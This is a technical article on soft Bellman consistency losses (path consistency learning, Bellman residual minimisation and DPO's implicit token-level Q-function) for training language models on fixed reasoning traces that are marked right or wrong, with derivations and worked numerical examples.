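# Soft Bellman consistency objectives for training language models to reason from fixed traces

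## Reasoning as a sequence of token choices, and the soft Bellman equation

Soft Bellman consistency objectives are a family of losses for training language models to reason better from a fixed collection of worked solutions, without sampling new ones during training. Each solution has a single mark for a right or wrong final answer. The losses come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward. Each loss penalises a model for violating the soft Bellman equation, which applies at every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution. The equation links how much more or less likely the trained model is than the original model to write that token with how much the token changes the prospect of a right answer.

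Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, built a typical dataset of traces, which are complete written solutions from the prompt to the last token. For the smaller of their mathematics models, they sampled ten solutions to every training problem in GSM8K (7,473 grade-school word problems) and MATH (7,500 competition problems), or roughly 150,000 traces. A script compared each final answer with the known one, and correct traces received a reward of 1. Such data don't show where a wrong solution went wrong, although, as Wang and colleagues point out, correctness often depends on a few key tokens. For example, a sign error in one line can ruin a solution whose other nineteen lines are fine. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens made a trace succeed or fail, and the main dispute about soft Bellman losses is whether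 they solve it any better than a loss that scores whole responses.

The simplest way to use such a store is to discard the wrong traces and train the model to imitate the rest. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write this method's update as a weight of 1 on every token of a correct trace and 0 on every token of a wrong one. The update therefore reinforces a mistake that the solution later repairs as much as the repair itself. Other methods can learn from wrong traces but need other kinds of data. In a comparison by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, the standard online algorithm PPO needs fresh samples throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not, but it trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and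 the store contains only single marked traces.

### States, actions and one reward at the end

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action a is the next token. The next state s′ is the old text with that token added to the end, so the transition is deterministic and the only randomness is in the choice of token. The policy π is the language model, which gives a probability π(a|s) to each possible next token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) formalized this token-level decision process in *From r to Q*, and most later papers use it.

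The reward r(s,a) is 0 for every token except the last, which earns the outcome reward R: 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Maximising expected reward alone would leave the problem badly underdetermined. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes, every policy that writes only correct traces scores a perfect 1, whether it keeps the full variety of the original model's correct solutions or recites a single one. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref. The objective becomes

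J(π) = E_π [ R − β Σ_t log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) ]

where E_π is the average over traces that π writes, the sum runs over the tokens of a trace, and log is the natural logarithm. The term inside the sum is the log-ratio. It is positive where the policy has made a token more likely than it was under the reference model and negative where it has made the token less likely. Its average under π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price per unit of movement.

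### From the objective to the equation

The soft value V(s) is the best score, reward minus penalty, that any policy can expect from the partial trace s onward. Once the trace has ended V is 0, since nothing remains to earn. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the best score still available after token a joins the text:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

Suppose the policy already behaves optimally from every s′ onward. At s it has only its next-token probabilities left to choose, and the best choice maximises

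Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero:

Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every token, the log-ratio must equal Q(s,a)/β plus a constant. The optimal probability is therefore proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), and dividing by Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on offline training of models that handle both images and text, follows the same steps for a whole response instead of a token.

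Put this solution back into the square bracket and something useful happens. The bracket becomes Q(s,a) − Q(s,a) + β log Z(s), and the token drops out. Every token gives the same value, so the average over tokens is that value too, and it is the soft value of the state:

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β )

where π* is the optimal policy. The expression for V, a log of a sum of exponentials, behaves as a softened maximum. With a large β it approaches the plain average of Q under the reference model, and as β shrinks to 0 it approaches the largest Q on offer. Taking logs of the second line and replacing Q by r + V(s′) gives the soft Bellman equation:

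V(s) − V(s′) = r(s,a) − β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

The equation holds at each token individually, including bad tokens that π* would hardly ever produce. The ordinary Bellman equation, which has no penalty, takes a hard maximum and holds with equality only for the best action, so the equality fails at any poor step in a stored trace. With the penalty, a poor step has a negative log-ratio that balances the fall in value. The equation can therefore be used on old traces, whoever or whatever wrote them. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) first showed this in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, for general decision problems and with a bonus for randomness in place of a reference model.

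The converse is also true, and training depends on it. If a policy π and a function V satisfy the equation at every state and for every token, then π is the optimal policy and V is its value. Wang, Hao and colleagues carry this theorem over from Nachum and colleagues. For traces of finite length, the proof starts by rearranging the equation to give π(a|s). Since these probabilities sum to 1 over all tokens, V(s) must equal the log-sum-exp above. V is 0 at finished traces, so working backwards one token at a time determines V, and therefore π, at every state. A training method can therefore minimise the squared residual, where the residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation. However, the theorem requires the equation to hold at every state and for every token, and a store of 150,000 traces visits almost none of the possible texts.

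### Two conventions for Q

Papers in this literature define Q in two ways. The convention above, also used in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the reference model out of Q, so π_ref appears separately in front of the exponential. Rafailov and colleagues and Ji and colleagues instead count β log π_ref(a|s) as part of the reward for each token. Their Q equals this one plus that term, which is negative, and their optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/β), with no π_ref in front. The second convention lets a paper identify Q directly with a language model's raw output scores. Q values from papers that use different conventions can be compared only after adding or removing the term. V is the same under both.

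*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the two forms side by side and, in its own version, also divides everything by β. Papers write the penalty strength as β, η or τ, and their reward scales also vary. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer 0 and a wrong one −1, rather than 1 and 0, which lowers the value of every state before the end of the trace by 1 and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

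### The soft value as a function of success probability

For a reward that arrives only at the end, the recursion for V collapses. Divide the log-sum-exp formula by β and exponentiate, and exp(V(s)/β) becomes the average of exp((r + V(s′))/β) over the reference model's next token. Apply the same step to V(s′), then to the state after that, until the trace ends. What remains, as Zhou and colleagues show, is an average over complete continuations written by the reference model:

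V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ]

With R equal to 1 or 0, this average has two terms. Let p be the probability that the reference model, left to finish from s, reaches a correct answer. Then exp(R/β) equals e^(1/β) with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so

V(s) = β log( 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1) )

A single number therefore contains all the information about a partial solution that the optimal policy requires, and that number is a property of the reference model, which never changes. The target stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas in most actor-critic methods, including PPO, the value network has to track a changing policy. The number can also be measured in principle. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the value of a prompt by sampling several answers from the reference model and averaging. A developer with only a fixed store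 of traces can do this for the prompts if the store holds several reference-model answers to each. Midway through a solution, however, there is usually only one continuation, so the only evidence about the unknown success probability p is whether that continuation was marked correct.

The formula also implies that the optimal policy's odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a more general relation that reduces to this one in the ordinary single-reward case. If p is exactly 0 or 1, every continuation earns the same reward, and the optimal policy is the same as the reference model. The success rate that a given β produces therefore depends on the reference model. By Dymetman's formulas, reaching 90% success takes a β of about 0.228 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it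 succeeds half the time.

### What happens when β is small

Practitioners tend to set β low. Wang, Hao and colleagues used 0.03, and at that setting e^(1/β) is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so unless success is all but impossible the 1 and the −1 in the formula hardly matter and

V(s) ≈ 1 + β log p

The values are close together, just below 1. A state with p = 0.8 has V = 0.993 and a state with p = 0.2 has V = 0.952, a gap of about 0.04 when the reward is 1. But the policy depends on V/β, and dividing the gap by β = 0.03 gives log 4, the log of the ratio of the two success rates. An error of a few hundredths in the value estimate would be small in most settings, but here it is enough to hide the difference between a good step and a bad one.

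In the same limit, the optimal probability of a token becomes π_ref(a|s) multiplied by p(s′)/p(s). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the reference model writes that token given that the finished trace is correct. The optimal policy is thus nearly the reference model conditioned on success. It gives wrong traces almost no probability and keeps the relative frequencies of the correct ones. Dymetman proves the convergence and shows that, among all policies that are always correct, the conditioned reference model is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

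Imitating correct traces is a much cruder method, but it has the same target as soft Bellman losses at small β. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that sampling from the base model, keeping the traces that pass the check and training on them minimises the KL divergence from the success-conditioned model to the policy. With unlimited samples from the reference model and a policy flexible enough to fit them, both methods produce the same policy. Soft Bellman losses at small β can therefore have an advantage only when traces are few, when wrong traces contain information that imitation discards, or when the policy cannot fit the target exactly.

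Dymetman has a small exact experiment on the last of these. The "language" has three tokens, every sequence has length three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time. The policy under training sees only the previous token, so it cannot in general copy the first token into third place. Maximising the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1 put 97% of the policy's probability on one of the nine correct sequences. Minimising the divergence that imitation minimises kept the variety but raised success only to about 39%. A modern language model can look back at all earlier tokens, so the size of the effect should not carry over, and a squared Bellman residual on stored traces differs from both losses. The experiment still shows that two methods with the same target can miss it in opposite directions, one by losing variety and the other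 by gaining little accuracy.

### A two-step example

In an example with β = 1, a problem needs two decisions. The reference model opens with a good step or a bad step, each with probability 0.5. It then finishes correctly with probability 0.8 after the good step and 0.2 after the bad step. The finish counts as a single action here, since the equations apply equally to blocks of tokens: the probabilities within a block multiply.

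From the start, overall success has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With e − 1 = 1.718, the success formula gives

- V(start) = log(1 + 0.5 × 1.718) = 0.620
- V(good) = log(1 + 0.8 × 1.718) = 0.865
- V(bad) = log(1 + 0.2 × 1.718) = 0.295

The opening step earns no reward, so Q for each opening is the value of the state it leads to. The optimal policy takes the good step with probability 0.5 × exp(0.865 − 0.620) = 0.639, up from 0.5, and the bad one with probability 0.361. At the finish, it multiplies the odds of success by e. After the good step, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 10.87 to 1, a probability of 0.916. After the bad step, they rise from 1 to 4 to 0.68 to 1, a probability of 0.405. The overall probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.731. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.111 gives 0.620, the value of the starting state.

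The example also shows how the two Q conventions differ. With β log π_ref included in Q, the good opening has Q = 0.865 + log 0.5 = 0.172 and the bad one has Q = −0.398, which is negative even though no reward in the problem is. Both conventions give the same policy.

At β = 0.1, the probability of the good step rises to 0.800, and both finishes are correct more than 99.9% of the time. Conditioning on success gives the same probability, because four in five of the reference model's correct traces open with the good step. Imitating correct traces would also learn 0.8, but from how often the good step appears in them, without evaluating individual tokens. This works when many stored traces share an opening, and much less well deep inside long solutions that no two traces share.

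Replacing Q in the policy formula with p, the reference model's plain success probability, skips the exponentials. For right-or-wrong rewards this ranks steps correctly, since V rises with p, but it gives them the wrong relative weights. At β = 0.1 the two openings would receive weights in the ratio e⁶, about 403 to 1, and the good step would have probability 0.998 instead of the optimal 0.800. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as reference model. Accuracy was close, 77.8% with plain expected reward and 78.4% with the soft value, but plain expected reward again moved the model further from the reference than it needed to, with a KL divergence of 6.39 against 2.65.

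At β = 1, the optimal policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation on both a correct and an incorrect trace with the same good opening. At the opening, the left side is 0.620 − 0.865 = −0.245, and the right side is 0 − log(0.639/0.5) = −0.245. If the trace ends correctly, the left side at the finish is 0.865 − 0 = 0.865, and the right side is 1 − log(0.916/0.8) = 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. If it ends with a wrong answer, the left side is still 0.865. The wrong finish has probability 0.0842 under the optimal policy and 0.2 under the reference model, so the right side is 0 − log(0.0842/0.2) = 0.865.

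All four possible traces look like this:

| Opening | Answer | Probability under reference | Probability under optimum | Log-ratio, opening | Log-ratio, finish | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.400 | 0.585 | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| Bad | Right | 0.100 | 0.146 | −0.325 | 0.705 | 0.380 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0.400 | 0.215 | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

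Adding the equation over a whole trace cancels the intermediate values and leaves R − V(start), so the total depends only on the outcome. It is 0.380 for a right answer and −0.620 for a wrong one. The same cancellation over any stretch of a trace gives what Nachum and colleagues call path consistency. The two correct traces have the same total, but it is divided very differently among their steps. In the one that opens badly, the opening contributes −0.325 even though the final answer is right, and the finish contributes 0.705 for the recovery.

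## An equation that holds along every trace: path consistency learning

Path consistency comes from adding up the soft Bellman equation over consecutive tokens. For a stretch of d tokens that starts at state s_i, the sum is

V(s_i) − V(s_{i+d}) = Σ_j [ r(s_j,a_j) − β log( π*(a_j|s_j) / π_ref(a_j|s_j) ) ]

where j runs from i to i+d−1. The values between the two ends cancel, just as they do over a whole trace, and it makes no difference who chose the tokens.

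Nachum and colleagues based a training method, Path Consistency Learning (PCL), on this fact. Their follow-up, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017), keeps the randomness bonus and adds a penalty for departing from an older version of the policy, whose parameters are a lagged average of past ones, and the same terms still cancel. Freezing that older policy at the starting model and dropping the randomness bonus gives the form above.

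### Why hard-max Q-learning lacks this property

Ordinary Q-learning has no penalty term and sets the value of an action to its reward plus the largest Q-value at the next state. Each update moves information back only one step, so some practitioners use a multi-step version, which sums the rewards from several stored steps and takes the maximum only at the end. Nachum and colleagues point out that this is unsound, because the rewards that follow a poor action have no fixed relation to what the best action would have earned.

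The two-step example from the previous section shows the fault. Without a penalty, both openings are worth 1, since a correct finish is available after either. But a stored trace with the good opening and a wrong finish gives that opening a two-step target of 0. Over the reference model's traces, the targets average 0.8 for the good opening and 0.2 for the bad one. These averages are the reference model's success rates after each opening, and traces from a different model would have produced different averages.

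The soft equation corrects for the writer's choices by subtracting β times the log-ratio. At β = 1, the right and the wrong finish then give the good opening the same target, its soft value of 0.865. (The correction uses the optimal policy's log-ratios, which nobody has when training starts, so PCL must learn π and V together.)

As the penalty weight β shrinks to zero, the log-ratio term does not vanish for poor actions. The log-probability of a poor action falls towards minus infinity just fast enough to keep β times the log-ratio equal to Q − V, the amount by which the action falls short. Multi-step Q-learning omits this term even though it stays the same size. A conference reviewer of the paper by Nachum and colleagues could not see how the equation would reduce to the hard-max one for such actions.

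### The converse theorem needs every state and every action

The previous section proved, for traces of finite length, that only the optimal policy and value satisfy the one-step equation at every state and for every action. Nachum and colleagues prove the same result for problems with no fixed end, provided a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. With this discount, the log-sum-exp update multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ, so it leaves only one function unchanged.

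Satisfying the equation on only some traces does not guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose a store holds only correct traces for some prompt, the policy equals the reference model, and V is 1 at every state before the end. All log-ratios are 0, and V stays constant until the last token, where its drop from 1 to 0 matches the reward of 1. The residual is therefore zero at every stored token, and training leaves the policy unchanged, even though it is not optimal unless the reference model already solves the problem every time. Adding one wrong trace for the same prompt rules out this solution. With an unchanged policy, the correct traces require V = 1 at the prompt and the wrong one requires V = 0, so the policy must change to satisfy the equation on all of them.

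*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), a later method for language models, requires the equation to hold only on the transitions that could occur when the reference model answers prompts from the training distribution. If the data cover exactly those transitions, the loss has a unique minimiser, whose policy is optimal. No finite store of traces covers them all, because a model that gives every token some probability can write any text.

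### The loss and its two updates

PCL trains a policy with parameters θ and a separate value network with parameters φ. For each stretch of d steps it computes the residual

C = −V_φ(s_i) + V_φ(s_{i+d}) + Σ_j [ r(s_j,a_j) − β log( π_θ(a_j|s_j) / π_ref(a_j|s_j) ) ]

and the loss is ½C² summed over stretches. Gradient descent gives

Δθ = η_π C Σ_j ∇_θ log π_θ(a_j|s_j)

Δφ = η_v C ( ∇_φ V_φ(s_i) − ∇_φ V_φ(s_{i+d}) )

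Here η_π and η_v are learning rates, and η_π absorbs the factor β that differentiation produces. The reference model is constant, so it contributes no gradient.

A positive C means the stretch turned out better than the current value and policy account for. The update makes its tokens more likely, raises the value at its start and lowers the value at its end. In the example, if the policy still equals the reference model, with V(good) = 0.8 and β = 1, a right finish has C = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a wrong finish has C = −0.8. The update therefore makes the right finish more likely and the wrong one less likely. Both residuals reach zero when V(good) is 0.865 and the right finish has probability 0.916.

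The rollout length d determines how far a reward travels in one update. With d = 1, it travels one token. Clavier and colleagues show what this means when the reward arrives only at the end and the model has a separate parameter for each state and token. The first update changes only the last token, and the first token changes only after as many updates as the trace has tokens. A larger d reduces the number of updates needed, and setting d to the length of the whole trace connects the reward directly to the prompt, as the later trajectory-level residuals do. But the same number C then multiplies the gradient of every token in the stretch, with no indication of which token was responsible. PCL reduces this problem by sliding its window along the trace one step at a time, which multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of the residuals of all the windows that contain it.

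In each round, PCL samples new traces from the current policy, updates on them, and adds them to the replay buffer, a store of past traces. It then draws old traces from the buffer and updates again. The draw favours traces with high reward, with 90% of the sampling weight depending on the exponential of a trace's total reward and the other 10% uniform. Many methods that reuse old traces have to correct for this with importance weights, which compare how likely the current policy and the trace's original source were to produce it. PCL doesn't need these weights because the equation it enforces holds on any path. Training on a fixed store of solutions amounts to keeping the buffer but no longer sampling new traces, which Nachum and colleagues did not do.

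### One network for policy and value

Training two language models, or even one with a large extra head, takes a lot of compute. Unified PCL uses a single network that outputs Q for each action. The formulas in the previous section give the value and policy from Q, and the loss is the same. Nachum and colleagues still found it useful to set a separate learning rate for the part of the gradient that passes through V. Merging the networks doesn't make up for missing data, because setting Q to 1 for every token still reproduces the do-nothing solution on a store of correct traces. Two later methods for language models, OREO and DQO, again train a separate value function.

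Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, applied the single-network form to text generation. They treated a language model's logits, its raw scores before normalisation, as the Q-values. Each update adjusts the scores of the whole vocabulary, because the log-probability includes the normalising sum, whereas ordinary Q-learning adjusts only the score of the token in the trace. Because their rewards came only at the end of a text, they trained on single-step and multi-step losses together, using values from a slowly updated copy of the network.

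Clavier and colleagues showed, however, that logits are an awkward starting point. Adding the same constant to every logit at a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining doesn't determine the overall level, which a single-network method uses as the value. If the reward is zero everywhere, the reference model is already optimal, yet its loss is positive because the arbitrary levels differ between states. Training would begin by correcting these differences. ShiQ subtracts the reference model's own logits and normalisers from the equation. In the notation used here, V(s) becomes β times the change in the log-normaliser since training began, which is zero at the start for every state.

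### How PCL relates to actor-critic and soft Q-learning

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) also trains a policy and a value network. Its policy update uses the advantage, which is the reward over a stretch plus the value at the end minus the value at the start. PCL's residual is the advantage minus β times the log-ratios. Nachum and colleagues note that PCL without the buffer becomes a slight variation of A2C as the penalty strength goes to zero.

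The extra term matters most when training reuses the same trace many times. On a stored correct trace, the advantage stays positive as long as the value at the start is below 1, so repeated A2C updates would keep raising the trace's probability. PCL's residual shrinks as the log-ratio grows and turns negative if the policy overshoots. A2C avoids the problem by using only traces from the current policy.

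Soft Q-learning is the other closely related method. Unified PCL with d = 1 is a form of soft Q-learning, and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies soft Q-learning as a one-step special case of PCL.

### The original experiments and the reviews

Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on small problems. One was a binary decision tree of depth 20 with random rewards on its edges. The others were algorithmic tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. In these tasks, a small recurrent network read characters from a grid and had to copy them, reverse them, remove duplicates or add numbers in base three. The baselines were A3C (the asynchronous version of A2C) and double Q-learning with prioritised replay.

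After a hyperparameter search for each method, PCL and A3C performed similarly on copying and reversing. PCL did clearly better than A3C on the tree, duplicate-removal and addition tasks, and better than Q-learning on every task. Unified PCL did slightly worse than PCL on the easier tasks and as well or better on the harder ones. Adding just ten expert traces to the buffer helped considerably on the hardest tasks, which fits the claim that the source of a trace doesn't matter. But the algorithmic tasks gave a reward for each correct character, and PCL collected new traces throughout training. A language model learning to reason from fixed traces, with a reward only at the end of each, has neither advantage, so these results are weak evidence about that setting.

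The conference reviews were mixed. One reviewer expected PCL to become a standard algorithm. Another asked why it needed a new name, since minimising the squared inconsistency is the same as minimising the empirical Bellman error. The same reviewer thought "bridging the gap" between value-based and policy-based learning overstated a result that depends on the randomness bonus, and pointed to similar equations in earlier work on inferring rewards from behaviour.

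The objection about the name is fair for single steps. Bellman residual minimisation dates back at least to 1985, and Yuan and colleagues returned to the older name for their language-model method. PCL added a residual that stays valid over many steps, even when the policy being trained did not choose the actions. But because PCL is closely related to Bellman residual minimisation, it inherits a known bias, which was the reviewer's main worry.

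### Random transitions bias the squared loss

When the environment picks the next state at random, the soft Bellman equation holds only on average, with the expected value of V(s′) in place of V(s′). A stored trace contains a single s′. Squaring the one-step residual computed from it gives, on average,

E[C²] = (E[C])² + Var( V(s′) )

Training should remove the first term, which is the error. It can also reduce the second term, which is unrelated to error, by making V flatter. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) describes this second term as an unwanted penalty that favours smooth value functions, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

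A small example shows the size of the effect. A model makes a search call and then has no choices left. Half the time the search returns a useful page and the answer is right; otherwise the answer is wrong. The true value is 0.5 before the call, then 1 after a useful page or 0 after a useless one. Minimising the squared one-step residuals over unlimited traces instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, which halves the difference in value between a useful page and a useless one. This happens because the wrong values have a lower average loss, 0.125 per trace compared with 0.25 for the true ones (leaving out the factor ½).

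The textbook fix is to draw two independent next states from the same point, but Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, observe that this is rarely possible outside a simulator. Antos and colleagues had already proposed training an auxiliary function to predict the average target and subtracting its squared error from the loss. That error contains the same variance as the loss, so subtracting it removes the variance. In the search example, the minimum moves back to 0.5, 1 and 0. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to the soft equation, where a setting η between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction is subtracted; η = 0 gives PCL's loss. This method requires training a third function, which introduces its own bias if it fits badly. *Sharp Analysis of Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding* (2020) states that the subtracted error converges to the variance given unlimited data and a rich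 enough class of auxiliary functions.

Plain text generation needs none of this, because the chosen token determines the next state and the variance of V(s′) is therefore zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that the double-sampling problem disappears here. Sampling tokens at random doesn't bring the problem back, because that randomness is in the action and the log-ratio accounts for it. A noisy grader would add variance, but that variance doesn't depend on V or π, so it doesn't move the minimum.

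Tool use can make transitions random. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's transitions as concatenation within a turn and as random once the turn ends, when a tool's output or a user's reply enters the text. *Agent-R1* (2025) likewise treats the deterministic token model as adequate for a single response but too restrictive for repeated interaction. A calculator that always returns the same answer causes no problem, but a live search engine may, as may an environment like the one in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter language model simulates the tools. A developer can rerun a simulator from the same point to get a second sample, which a fixed store of traces does not allow.

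Oh and colleagues prove that β times the optimal policy's log-ratio still equals Q − V exactly under random transitions. But the terms no longer telescope, because each tool response adds a gap between the value of the resulting state and the value expected, and these gaps do not cancel over the trace.

Random transitions also weaken a guarantee about data. For plain text with a reward of at most 1, the log-ratios of a whole trace add up to (R − V(start))/β, so the optimal policy can make no trace more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. With random transitions, the gaps can accumulate, and this argument fails. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a weaker bound, which allows the reference model's probability of an event to shrink like a power of p greater than 1, where p is the event's probability under the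 optimal policy. Situations already uncommon for the optimal agent can therefore be far rarer in the reference model's traces, and Liu shows that for large β this can increase the number of samples needed.

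## The view that DPO already learns a token-level Q-function

PCL has to learn a value along with the policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary for ordinary text because DPO already fits a soft Q-function for every token, even though its loss contains no Bellman equation. If they are right, anyone with a DPO-trained model can read off which tokens helped and which hurt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, accepts the argument and suggests that credit assignment may be a "free" by-product of preference training.

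### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO learns from comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each response a hidden reward r and assumes that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.731. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, because only differences count.

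Developers used to fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then train the policy against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages. They treated the whole response y to a prompt x as one action, for which the optimal-policy formula rearranges to

r(y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels from the difference. Putting the policy under training in place of π* and taking the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability gives the DPO loss:

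L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

A gradient step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the current model gives the wrong ordering. That probability starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 once the model clearly ranks the pair correctly.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to solutions marked right or wrong by pairing each correct solution with an incorrect one. Problems whose stored solutions are all correct or all incorrect supply no pairs.

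Marks of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one fit the Bradley–Terry model badly. Under the model, the right answer should win 73.1% of the time, but a checking script ranks it higher every time. In the two-step example at β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios add up to 0.380 on a right trace and −0.620 on a wrong one. The gap is 1, and the DPO loss is 0.313. Widening the gap to 5 cuts the loss to 0.007, and no finite gap minimises it. A policy with a gap of 5 on every such pair is optimal for a reward of 5 at β = 1, or for a reward of 1 at β = 0.2. So with a perfectly consistent grader, how far the policy moves depends on when training stops as well as on β.

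### From whole responses to tokens

The 2023 derivation of DPO treats a response as a single unit, so it assigns no reward to individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues later redid the derivation for a deterministic token-level decision process. In this version, a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the sums for two responses.

They then prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this process. Q determines V through the log-sum-exp formula, and the reward is then r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). In the other direction, the reward determines Q through the same backward recursion, from the last token to the prompt, that proved the converse theorem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) writes out this recursion for a reward given once, at the end of the response. The proof relies on a growing text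 never returning to an earlier state, so it does not carry over to processes with loops.

Path consistency over the whole response now gives

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(prompt) + Σ_t β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. What is left is the Bradley–Terry probability with summed log-ratios in place of rewards. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this is the DPO loss again, unchanged. (The β log Z(x) that cancelled in the 2023 derivation is V(prompt) under another name.)

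Each term in that sum is one token's advantage, Q − V. DPO therefore always fits the optimal advantage function of some reward. Rafailov and colleagues also infer that searching for the most likely response under a DPO model, as beam search does, amounts to searching with a value function.

Adding up a DPO model's log-ratios gives the change in value between two points in a response, but because of the cancellation it never gives V(prompt). The log-ratios therefore contain no estimate of how hard the problem was to begin with.

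### Reward shaping

Many different sets of token rewards lead to the same preferences. Take any function Φ of the text so far that is 0 once the text is finished, and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Over a whole response, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ(prompt). That term is the same for every response to the prompt, so shaping doesn't change the best policy or the difference in total reward between any two of those responses.

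But the individual token rewards can change a great deal. In the two-step example, let Φ be 3 after the good opening and 0 everywhere else. The good opening now earns 3, a right finish after it earns −2, and a wrong finish earns −3. The totals are still 1 and 0, but anyone who took the token rewards as credit would conclude that the right finish was a mistake.

DPO avoids this ambiguity because a model whose probabilities sum to 1 can express only one member of the family as a log-ratio. That member is r + V(s′) − V(s), which comes from setting Φ = V. It equals β times the optimal log-ratio and is the only member whose soft value is 0 at every state. The good opening therefore gets 0.245 whatever Φ one starts from. The main theorem of Rafailov and colleagues is that every family of rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has a member that equals β times the log-ratio for some policy.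 *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) draws the corollary that, with deterministic transitions, the optimal advantage can serve as the reward.

### Optimal for some reward

The theorem is about which rewards a policy can represent and doesn't guarantee that training finds the right one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Suppose someone trains a model to choose the bad opening 90% of the time in the two-step problem. At β = 1, that model is optimal for a reward of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for opening badly and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for opening well. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation exactly for this reward, even though the reward favors the bad opening.

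Later papers have found the same structure in models that never went through DPO. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse soft Q-learning, in which a token's log-probability is the task reward plus a difference of values that telescopes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction are the optimal Q-function of an "endogenous" reward. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is doubtful for text from the internet. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this endogenous reward but warns that it mainly measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction. A common mistake can therefore receive a higher reward than an unusual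 but valid step.

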